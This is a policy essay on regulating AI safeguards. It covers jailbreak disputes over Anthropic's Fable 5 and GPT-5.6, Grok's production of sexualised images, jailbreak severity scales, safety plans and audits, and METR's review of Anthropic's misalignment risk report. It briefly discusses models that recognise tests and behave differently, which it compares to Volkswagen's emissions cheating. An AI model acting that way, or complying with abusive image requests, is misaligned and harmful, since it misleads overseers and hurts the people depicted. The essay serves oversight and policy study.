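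The new classifier flagged more harmless coding requests from programmers. This partly bears out Moussouris's prediction that any fix would weaken the model for defenders, although Anthropic did block the technique. After the model's return, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders" and argued that flaws in software don't disappear because a model makes them harder to find. Anthropic didn't say how many more harmless requests the classifier flagged, so outsiders can't judge whether closing a hole that gave attackers little was worth the disruption to programmers.

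### GPT-5.6 and the timing of a restriction

The government's treatment of OpenAI the same month makes it even harder to find a consistent threshold. It only asked the company to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, and OpenAI complied. The AI Security Institute had reportedly found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, while nobody had reported one for Fable 5. If the government had based its decisions on the severity of known jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 would have faced the harsher measure.

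Timing and cooperation are the more likely explanation. A staged release restricts a model before the public has it, so officials can examine its safeguards without taking a tool away from people who already depend on it. This is much less disruptive than a recall, and the developer has less reason to fight it. But a restriction on an unreleased model attracts little attention, so officials face less pressure to explain or end it.

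### Grok's sexualised images

The Fable 5 dispute concerned a way around the safeguards, whereas Grok's ordinary safeguards barely worked. In late December 2025, users of X, xAI's social network, began asking Grok to edit photographs that other people had posted so that women appeared in bikinis, transparent clothing or sexual poses. Grok often complied and publicly posted the resulting images, some of which showed children.

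The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a sample of 20,000 images to estimate that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate does not separate images made with the subject's consent from those made without it, but there would be many victims even if only a small fraction were made without consent.

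The company's first major response came on January 9, 2026, when X restricted image generation through Grok's account on the network to paying subscribers. People could still use the separate Grok app without paying. Payment leaves a record that may help the police find an offender, but a person's willingness to pay has nothing to do with whether they intend to abuse somebody. The British government objected that X had merely turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service.

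On January 14, X announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. It also said it would block users from generating such images in countries where the images were illegal. Because the regional limit depends on the user's location rather than the victim's, someone in a country without such a law could still make an image of a woman in Britain and send it there.

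Reuters then tested whether the changes had worked. Its reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded photographs of themselves and colleagues, and told Grok that the people in them had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January, and 29 of 43 (67%) in a second round at the end of the month. Rival chatbots refused the same or very similar requests. The samples are small, but they are large enough to show that the safeguard failed, because it let through most plain requests.

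The company's safeguards also had problems beyond images. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that in July, attacks costing under $300 broke the safeguards of both Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, while those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.

### What regulators did about Grok

Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest, blocking Grok on January 10 and 11. Malaysia restored access on January 23, after X introduced further safeguards, and Indonesia followed on February 1 on condition that the company kept its promises. As with Fable 5, officials cut off access first and accepted better behavioural safeguards afterwards. Reuters was still getting sexualised images from Grok in the United States and Britain after Malaysia restored access. Grok may have behaved differently in Malaysia, but the results are a good reason for officials to run their own tests before lifting a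 block.

Elsewhere, authorities mostly used existing laws and left the service running while they investigated:

| Authority | Step | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator | Investigation of X, January 12 | Did X protect people in Britain from illegal content? |
| California's attorney general | Investigation, January 14; demand to stop, January 16 | Did xAI break state law on such images? |
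| European Commission | Proceedings under the Digital Services Act, January 26 | Did X assess and reduce the risks before adding Grok's functions? |
| Britain's Information Commissioner | Investigation of X and xAI, February 3 | Did the companies use personal data lawfully and build in safeguards? |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | Inquiry into X, February 17 | Did X comply with EU data protection law? |

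The Commission's question is closest to management-based regulation because it concerns what X did before launch. A company could lose on that point even if its later filters were excellent. Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service because of how the Online Safety Act treats chatbots. The law therefore covered Grok's images on X better than the same images made in the Grok app.

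The case also changed the law. In February, Britain brought into force an offence that punishes users who create intimate images of adults without their consent or ask someone else to. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to add a prohibition aimed at providers to the AI Act. It covers systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems placed on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such material. Providers had until December 2, 2026, to comply.

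The second part matters more for general-purpose products such as Grok, whose makers can truthfully deny that abuse is their purpose. It makes a product's legality depend on whether its safeguards are adequate. The wording does not favor refusals, filters or access restrictions over one another, and "reasonable" implies that a safeguard can sometimes fail and still be lawful. A system that complied with most plainly worded abusive requests would be very hard to defend, while one whose safeguards failed only after days of expert work would probably pass. Regulators and courts will have to decide where to draw the line between these cases.

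Behavioural safeguards suit sexualised image editing better than they suit cybersecurity. A filter can't verify that the woman in a photograph has consented, or that a penetration tester has a client's permission. But Grok's developer can block all sexualised edits of real people with almost no loss of legitimate work, while blocking all exploit writing would seriously hinder defenders. The case for restricting access therefore depends partly on how much legitimate use a blanket refusal would prevent.

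### Anthropic's severity scale

The Fable 5 dispute dragged on partly because the two sides had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. In early July, Anthropic published its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Its five levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

An assessor scores the jailbreak on the four axes that Anthropic outlined in June: capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. A top score for capability gain means that the output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up. The score falls if much of the output is wrong and only an expert could pick out the useful parts. Discoverability scores range from zero for a secret technique that took specialists months to find to full marks for a public one.

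The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level. Assessors can raise this level, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem or if the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with another, but they cannot lower it. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, the top of the scale, and a textbook example of a common database attack rates CJS-0, the bottom (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

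If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0. This is why, in Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that would have been rated severe in December 2021 is rated zero today, although the model behaves the same way in both cases. A CJS score therefore needs a date, since an old score may be misleading.

In the scale's terms, the disagreement over Amazon's finding was about capability gain. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do everything in the report, the gain was zero and the finding was only informational. If officials were right that the technique might reach abilities unique to Mythos, the gain was above zero and the other axes also mattered. By mid-June the press had described the technique and Moussouris had called it simple, so it would have scored high on discoverability and probably on ease of weaponisation too. A small disagreement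 about capability gain could therefore have changed the rating by several levels. Using the scale would have shown both sides that they needed to search for harder flaws with the same technique, though they would still have had to do that search.

Adding the axes together can also give very different techniques the same score. Suppose each axis ran from 0 to 4 and counted equally. A public trick that gave beginners slight help with many kinds of attack might score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A technique that gave expert-level help but was a little harder to find and use might score 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 13. Most security officials would worry much more about the second technique. They could raise its level under the draft's discretionary rule, but they would then be relying on judgement rather than the score.

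### Two alternatives

The think tank CNAS proposed its own four axes on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. They partly overlap with Anthropic's.

| What the assessor asks | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous or new is the help? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| Does it survive long conversations and agentic tasks? | No separate axis | Depth |
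| How much effort does an attack take? | Ease of weaponisation | No separate axis |
| How easily can others get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth is a useful addition because someone who wants an agent to carry out a whole intrusion gets much less help from a jailbreak that lasts for one answer than from one that persists. Under Anthropic's draft, an assessor would have to fit that difference into another axis.

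The proposals differ more in who does the work. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a standing process for receiving reports, reproducing each jailbreak, testing it on models from across the industry and assessing its severity. It also wants the two agencies to meet developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Anthropic plans to use its scale to decide its own response, although it hopes governments will adopt the same terms.

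This matters because developers have an interest in low scores. Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* draws on experience at FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many leading developers. According to Gleave, the companies listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. Anthropic's floor stops a company from lowering a score after calculating it, but not from choosing low scores for each axis. Testers have the opposite incentive, because a severe finding brings them more attention. A neutral assessor would therefore help both sides.

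The Frontier Model Forum proposed an industry-wide scale for jailbreaks in November. It grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). The scale follows the style of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for two decades to rate software flaws. A scale backed by the forum is more likely to be widely used than one company's draft. In testimony to US lawmakers in June, Meserole (2026), the forum's executive director, listed its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, a list that does not include xAI.

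### What a severity score leaves open

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in how the security industry scores software flaws. The industry uses several systems because no single score was enough. CVSS rates a flaw's severity, EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it soon, and SSVC helps an organisation decide how to respond. A hospital may reasonably repair a moderate flaw that criminals are already using before a critical one that nobody has exploited.

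A jailbreak score is most useful for the first of these jobs. Developers and governments can use it to show that a finding is trivial, rank reports by urgency, and discuss the same facts. If a scale had been in place on June 11, officials could at least have asked Amazon and Anthropic to score the finding separately and explain where they differed.

Choosing a response is harder to reduce to a number. CNAS lists responses ranging from fixing the one jailbreak to cutting off public access, with broader safeguard repairs and limiting access to users with verified identities in between. It says that higher risk calls for a stronger and faster response but does not attach scores to these steps. Anthropic promises to begin emergency measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, but the company still decides whether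 to withdraw the model.

Scores also cover only the jailbreaks that someone has found and reported. A model with three low-rated jailbreaks after thousands of hours of expert testing may be safer than a model with none after an afternoon of testing. A jailbreak scale is little use when the safeguard fails without a jailbreak. Grok's users mostly made plain requests, and other "nudification" tools already existed, so an assessor who looked only at capability gain might have rated the problem as minor. The harm came from making the function available to millions of people, right next to their targets' photographs.

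## When required safety plans become paperwork

Severity scales rate a safeguard's failures after someone finds them. Management-based rules are meant to reduce risk earlier by requiring developers to make their own safety plans. Governments have regulated food and chemicals this way for decades. Researchers have found that some plans reduced the danger, while others led to paper compliance, in which a firm completes the required documents without reducing the risk.

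### What a regulator can measure

Coglianese and Lazer favour requiring firms to plan when the firms differ from one another and results are hard to measure, because prescriptive and performance-based rules then work badly. A prescriptive rule suits firms that are alike and have stable methods, since one good method fits them all. A performance-based rule needs a result that officials can measure easily. Planning relies on firms' knowledge of their own hazards, which is usually greater than officials'.

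Meat safety is one example. US inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture therefore required each plant to identify the steps at which it could control contamination, set a limit for each step, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and keep records showing it had stayed within the limits.

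A performance-based rule is hard to apply to refusals because the goal is fewer successful attacks, and nobody can count the attacks that a refusal prevented. An official can send a model 300 dangerous requests and count the refusals, but that count is a substitute measure. Coglianese and Lazer accept a substitute if it tracks the real result closely. For example, regulators can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs, without a detector in the chimney, because a tonne of a given fuel releases much the same amount of gas whoever burns it. A refusal rate has no such stable relationship to successful attacks, because attackers change their requests when the model refuses, and the answer they eventually get may be worthless or exactly what they needed.

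Access restrictions have a similar problem. An official can count the accounts with permission to write exploits, but the count doesn't show how many attacks the restriction stopped.

In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, Coglianese accepts that performance standards can work when AI is part of a larger system that officials can test. For instance, an AI-assisted brake has to stop the car within a set distance, but a general-purpose model has no single job to test. Standards bodies have asked for algorithms that are "safe" and "fair", but Coglianese points out that regulators still have to decide how safe is safe enough and how to measure it.

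### Leashes and their conditions

Coglianese and Crum compare fixed rules to road guardrails, which protect drivers without further human attention. They think AI is too varied and changes too quickly for such rules. A ban on using race as a variable, for example, wouldn't stop a model from discriminating if it learned to rely on postcodes that correlate with race. They prefer management-based regulation, with records that outsiders could audit. They compare this to a leash, which allows movement but protects people only while somebody holds the other end.

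Coglianese and Crum give the example of a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't classify her, and the human monitor was allegedly watching television. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. Nobody can know whether this would have saved her, but it shows how a good reviewer can find gaps in a company's testing. A developer's refusal tests can likewise miss a subject that its staff didn't think of, even if they cover the others thoroughly.

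Coglianese and Crum would reserve these duties for AI that could do significant harm, and suggest asking first whether a human doing the same task would need regulation. Exploit writing would probably qualify, since a human tester needs the client's permission. They would also make the duties stricter as the danger increases and when a developer has a record of failures. A developer whose safeguards had already failed might face more frequent monitoring, or need the regulator's approval for its plan. They say the regulator has to check how well firms supervise themselves, because otherwise firms may "go through the motions".

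Coglianese and Crum would also allow a fixed rule where the risk and the remedy are clear, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis hotline details when a user asks about self-harm. By the same reasoning, a lawmaker could require vetting for access to one well-defined function and leave the other safeguards to the developer's plan. So Coglianese and Crum's argument is a poor basis for rejecting every mandatory access restriction.

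### Why a firm may prefer not to look

Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model to work out what a regulator has to enforce. Let *C* be the cost of making a plan and *M* the firm's gain or loss from carrying it out. The firm doesn't know *M* until it has made the plan, so it first estimates the expected value, E(*M*). Without regulation, it will plan if E(*M*) is greater than *C* and carry out the plan if *M* turns out to be positive.

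If firms don't expect planning to be worthwhile but the resulting changes would pay for themselves, the government only has to require the plan. Massachusetts, for example, required firms to look for ways to reduce their use of toxic chemicals but didn't require them to act on what they found. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

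The regulator must enforce both planning and acting if both cost the firm money. Coglianese and Lazer think that is probably the most common situation. Misuse of AI appears to fit it, because a firm loses customers when it blocks or restricts a function, while most of the harm from an attack falls on people who never bought the product.

Requiring firms to fix the problems they find, without also requiring them to look, can make matters worse. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that an investigation will reveal a way to save $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so an investigation that costs less than that is worthwhile. Now add a 10% chance that it will reveal a problem the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million fixing. The expected result becomes $100,000 − $200,000 = −$100,000, so the firm is better off not investigating. An AI developer would face the same calculation if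 it had to withdraw a profitable function every time it found a serious jailbreak. This is a good reason for the EU's Code to require tests under attack as well as a response to the results.

The penalty also has to be large enough to deter violations. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for departing from its published framework. If the chance of detection were 20%, the expected fine would be at most $200,000. A company that expected to lose $50 million in sales by keeping a promise to vet users would need some other reason to keep it, such as fear of lawsuits or damage to its reputation.

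Inspectors can't easily make up for these weak incentives. The advantage of management-based regulation is that firms can find hazards that outsiders would miss, but as Coglianese and Lazer point out, those are also the hazards a firm can most easily hide.

### How appearances come to count as compliance

A safety duty can lose its force even when a firm hides nothing. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination but only partly defined compliance. Employers created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers spread these structures from firm to firm, and judges increasingly took their existence as a sign that an employer had treated people fairly.

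In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues examined a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges had increasingly deferred to employers' own compliance structures, which meant that employers helped decide what the law required of them.

"Adequate safeguards" is at least as vague a term as "discrimination", and far fewer companies are setting industry practice. The EU's Code often expects developers to match the state of the art, which is largely what the leading developers do. If they all protect a function with refusals and filters, regulators may come to see that combination as compliance before anyone has shown that it is enough. The same could happen with weak vetting. A common practice can still be a good one, and Edelman's court study measured what judges accepted, not whether each grievance procedure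 worked. Regulators should therefore want evidence that a common safeguard is effective.

Kimberly Krawiec described a financial motive for superficial compliance in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). American law often treats a company more leniently if it has an effective internal compliance programme. Courts have trouble telling effective programmes from cosmetic ones, so a company can buy a cosmetic one and receive lenient treatment while misconduct continues. Krawiec found little evidence that internal compliance programmes reduced misconduct. After an attack, an AI developer could similarly show a court a high refusal score that had little to do with how the attacker got help.

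Auditors may not notice when a safety plan has become paperwork. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors often examine an organisation's system for controlling its work instead of the work itself. The organisation then learns to produce whatever records the auditors can check. OpenAI has proposed that an independent auditor verify each year that a developer is following its own framework. The auditor could confirm that staff had run every listed test and that the right committee had approved the results, yet learn very little about whether a criminal could get a working exploit from the model.

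Ari Waldman's *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) applies Edelman's argument to privacy. Companies responded to broad legal duties with privacy officers, impact assessments, training sessions and compliance software. Waldman argues that these often documented compliance and protected the company but had little effect on how its products handled personal data.

Facebook's outside assessments show that a company can receive a favourable audit despite a serious privacy failure. A settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required the company to have its privacy programme assessed every two years. The accounting firm PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. Yet in December 2015, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained users' data through an outside app.

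### What researchers found when they measured results

These accounts explain how plans can become empty, but not how often they do. Coglianese and Nash (2006) noted that researchers had done relatively few empirical studies of management-based strategies. Lori Bennear published one of the most useful of these studies in 2007.

In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Bennear compared changes in emissions at just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, some in the 14 US states that had adopted pollution-prevention planning laws in the 1990s and the rest in states that had not. Plants under the planning laws reduced their toxic releases by about 30% relative to the others and were more likely to take steps to cut pollution at its source. Bennear could no longer detect the effect after about six years.

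The result is strong evidence that planning can do more than produce documents, although the plants reported their own releases. The effect faded, perhaps because plants made the cheap improvements first and then ran out of them, or because managers lost interest. Either way, the fading is a warning for AI, because a planning law's early success wouldn't show that it still worked years later. Factories also use much the same chemicals from year to year, whereas an AI developer may have to deal with new capabilities several times a year.

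Food safety plans have a mixed record. Coglianese and Crum cite a 2017 study by Travis Minor and Matt Parrett, which found that illnesses fell after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required juice producers to adopt safety plans. But the rule also requires producers to treat juice to reduce the most relevant germ 100,000-fold. The drop in illness is therefore better evidence for combining a plan with a measurable standard than for relying on a plan alone.

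The early inspection figures for fish were much worse. According to Coglianese and Lazer, FDA inspectors visited each processor about once a year and looked at a single product line. In about half of these visits the line wasn't running, so the inspectors could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most fish processors still had plans that violated it.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, including some that had publicly committed to finding and reporting their own violations. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely when they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation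 could not replace ordinary enforcement.

The study gives some reason to doubt the promises Anthropic made in June 2026 to help get Fable 5 back online, because the company made them after the government had cut off access. It doesn't show that Anthropic will break them. Factories under the Clean Air Act are a distant comparison, and Anthropic had supported outside testing before the dispute. But the study suggests that officials should keep checking after the crisis has passed.

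### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had most likely reached a very hot duct, a danger that successive design changes had introduced decades earlier.

The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, the kind of document Google DeepMind's framework now requires for some models. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared it for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

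Much of the trouble came from a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the people involved were documenting a conclusion they had already reached. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the ministry when it handed over the work. QinetiQ approved the result without checking it properly.

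AI developers can easily make the same assumption about a new model if its predecessors have been public for months without a catastrophe. A weaker model's record is poor evidence about a stronger one, just as the Nimrod's early flights were poor evidence about the aircraft after its design changed. An AI safety case can also leave hazards unresolved. For example, a developer might promise further work on how well refusals hold up in long agentic tasks, yet conclude in the same document that its safeguards are adequate.

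### Volkswagen's two sets of results

Volkswagen cheated under a performance-based rule. The United States limited how much nitrogen oxide a car could emit, and laboratories measured it by running cars through a standard driving cycle on rollers. Volkswagen equipped its diesel cars with software that recognised the test from signs such as steering wheel position. The software switched the emission controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road.

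Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable instruments. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit on the road and another 5 to 20 times. The company blamed technical problems for more than a year before admitting in September 2015 that it had used the software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

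Like the laboratory cycle, a refusal test is standardised and a developer can prepare for it. Training on similar questions can raise the score, as with China's question banks, so the score can mislead even if nobody cheats. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

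The researchers caught Volkswagen by testing the cars in ordinary use, without relying on the company's equipment or choice of conditions. Reuters similarly tested the public version of Grok after X announced new limits. A high-risk system like Fable 5 is harder for outsiders to test, because a skilled tester's requests look like misuse and the developer may ban the account.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

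Anthropic's safety policy now relies heavily on its Risk Reports, so their quality matters. The August report is 186 pages long. One section covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. It bases its argument on eight numbered claims, including that severe, hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely.

In October, METR published its assessment of that section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. But it thought so mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

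The reviewers were much more critical of the evidence. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A regulator who asked only whether the risk was low would have accepted the report, but would have had good reason to send it back after asking whether the company's methods would reveal a serious problem. The second question matters more for the next release, because reassurance based on the models' limited capabilities weakens as they improve.

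The review shows that a long, structured report can reach a reasonable conclusion on inadequate evidence. It concerned misalignment, so it doesn't show how well Anthropic's refusals or filters prevent misuse. The comparison with the Nimrod is imperfect, since Anthropic listed several weaknesses in its own argument and gave critics a fuller version than the public received.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The review was partly an audit of documents, the kind Power worried about, but the expert readers still found serious gaps.

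METR also reviewed what Anthropic wrote about AI systems automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the resulting catastrophic risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), completed in November with much more access to private data, concluded that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low but that they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated research since the previous report, which illustrates why a regulator needs to follow changes to a plan as well as results under it.

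The reviewers' better access did not give the public better evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points that mattered most.

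Ajeya Cotra had warned about this in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra, who works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued that it was premature to talk of verifying companies' safety claims, because those about losing control of AI were "far too high-level and imprecise" to confirm or disprove. She said outside investigators should concentrate on producing and publishing new evidence.

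Claims about refusals are often more precise. For example, an outsider with the same prompts could check Astra's refusal rate. But OpenAI's broader conclusion, that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, is much closer to what Cotra criticised. A regulator who verified the refusal rate would still have no settled way to infer that conclusion from it.

### Why regulators may still prefer plans

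Defenders of management-based rules can argue that the alternatives have the same weaknesses or worse ones. Volkswagen evaded a numerical emissions standard, so replacing safety plans with test scores wouldn't stop firms from gaming the rules. A prescriptive rule is easier to enforce, but a regulator that doesn't yet know which safeguards work could require the wrong ones and discourage developers from finding better ones.

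After the Nimrod disaster, Haddon-Cave proposed reforming safety cases rather than abolishing them. *The Nimrod Review* recommended calling them "risk cases" and making them shorter, easier to understand and more closely tied to the people who operated the aircraft. Even a bad plan gives investigators a record to examine after an accident. Because BAE Systems had been required to list hazards, Haddon-Cave could identify the ones it had left open.

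Regulators can also add measurable standards to a plan. The US Department of Agriculture made meat plants analyse their hazards and also tested their meat for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. It considered the tests inadequate alone, because inspectors could take only a limited number of samples. Refusal tests could similarly supplement a safety plan. They would catch a developer whose safeguards had plainly failed, while the plan covered dangers that the test questions missed. Regulators would also need clear legal authority to enforce such standards. In 2001 a court held that the department lacked the power to enforce its *Salmonella* standard, partly because the tests counted contamination already on the meat when it reached the plant.

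Short and Toffel's results suggest that more inspection could correct much of the remaining weakness. Inspection should be easier for advanced AI than for most industries regulated this way, because there are fewer companies to inspect. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, one US rule on chemical accidents covered more than 25,000 facilities and another more than 15,000. Brookings estimates that California's AI law applies to five to eight companies. A government could afford to examine each company's plan before a major release, as Canada did for fish processors, and to keep inspectors at each company permanently.

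The inspectors would need to understand the safety plans they were reading. The US meat inspectors were in every plant continuously, but most could judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was adequate. Two of the largest inspection offices said they might need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. Hiring private auditors would add expertise, but auditors whom the developer chooses and pays have a reason to be lenient.

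Delay would do even more damage in AI. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, so an official who took six months to review Fable 5's safety plan would have finished after Fable 5.2 was released.

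## What evidence regulators should demand

A refusal rate is evidence of safety only if the developer can connect it to the harm that the refusals should prevent. The AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating safeguards set out five steps for doing this. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, lists the safeguards it will use, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and then decides whether this work justifies release. Outsiders should gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer gathered, and the institute would like them to criticise the final justification too.

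The developer's initial wording of the requirement matters a lot. A usage policy that forbids cyberattacks puts the duty on the customer. The institute would have the developer instead require that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model. A tester can then show if the safeguards fail to meet that requirement.

A developer's final justification is a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes an "inability" case, in which the developer argues that the model can't do the dangerous thing, from a case that relies on safeguards. Regulators need to know which one a developer is making. A model too weak to help with an attack would be safe even if its refusals were useless, but a much more capable successor with the same refusals might not be.

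### A worked safety case

The institute's steps don't settle how strong safeguards have to be. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how an imaginary developer could set a numerical standard. The developer claims that its assistant, with safeguards on, adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm, *T*, measured, for example, in deaths per year.

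Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps toward a particular harm. Paid testers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). Plotting the requests each tester gets fulfilled against the hours spent shows how much time the safeguards add to an attack.

The developer then converts time into risk:

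*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of people who attempt the attack each year, *D* is the damage if one succeeds, *f*(*t*) describes how long they are willing to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. Safeguards work by delaying success. If a project needs 300 answers and an unprotected model supplies ten a day, collecting them takes 30 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days, attackers need 90 days to reach the same chance of success, and many will give up first.

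Suppose ten people try each year. Averaged over how long they persist, each has a 1% chance of succeeding without the assistant, 10% with an unprotected one and 2% with the protected one. The expected number of successes a year is therefore 0.1, 1 and 0.2, so the protected assistant adds 0.1. If each success causes $1 billion of damage, the assistant adds $100 million a year in expected harm, and the developer must show that this is below *T*. A regulator can challenge each of these numbers much more easily than a statement that the safeguards are adequate.

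Besides using refusals and filters, the imaginary developer checks users' identities so that someone it has banned can't easily open another account. Clymer and colleagues would have a separate team test how long it takes to get around a ban, and add that time to the main testers' results. A company with open sign-up therefore couldn't cite this safety case to justify relying on behavioural safeguards alone.

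The example also assumes a fairly weak attacker, a novice with less than $30,000 who needs more than two weeks. Clymer and colleagues call the model's parameters highly uncertain and say the argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm. A single exploit for hospital software could be such a case.

### A stated threat and an acceptable risk

If a developer files a statement naming the attacker, the harm and the acceptable risk before testing begins, it cannot decide what counts as success after seeing the results. The statement itself is not evidence of whether the safeguards work.

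A developer could most easily game this requirement by choosing a convenient threat, for example by promising protection against novices when its model's main danger is the help it gives to skilled criminals. An outside audit can also be ineffective if its scope is too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law on auditing AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

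A regulator can use a standard list of criteria to find gaps in a developer's safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. Such a list can show that a developer never set a risk limit. Whether a limit is low enough is a political judgement, and for catastrophic harm the government should make it.

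### Testers with enough time and access

Independent experts should attack the system that the public will use, with every safeguard on. They also need access to the model behind the safeguards. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* calls for a version of the model without trained refusals, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, permission to train the model further, and regular discussions with the developer's technical staff. Switching off one safeguard can reveal a failure in another, as it did when SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

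Developers can get a flattering result by hiring friendly testers, giving them little time or defining success narrowly. They can also train the model on the testers' attempts, so that it resists only those testers. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers hire testers with a record of breaking safeguards, pay them large sums for succeeding and give them no shares in the company. They also suggest that developers use the testers' attempts only for routine fixes they would also make after release.

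The regulator should see the hours each tester spent and when each bypass occurred. If three testers got through after 5, 8 and 11 hours, and a fourth failed after 200, an average would hide that most needed little more than a day's work.

### What zero successes can prove

If testers make *n* independent attempts and none succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate *p* is about 3/*n*, as in the auditor's sampling example. The bound is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* when *p* is small, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

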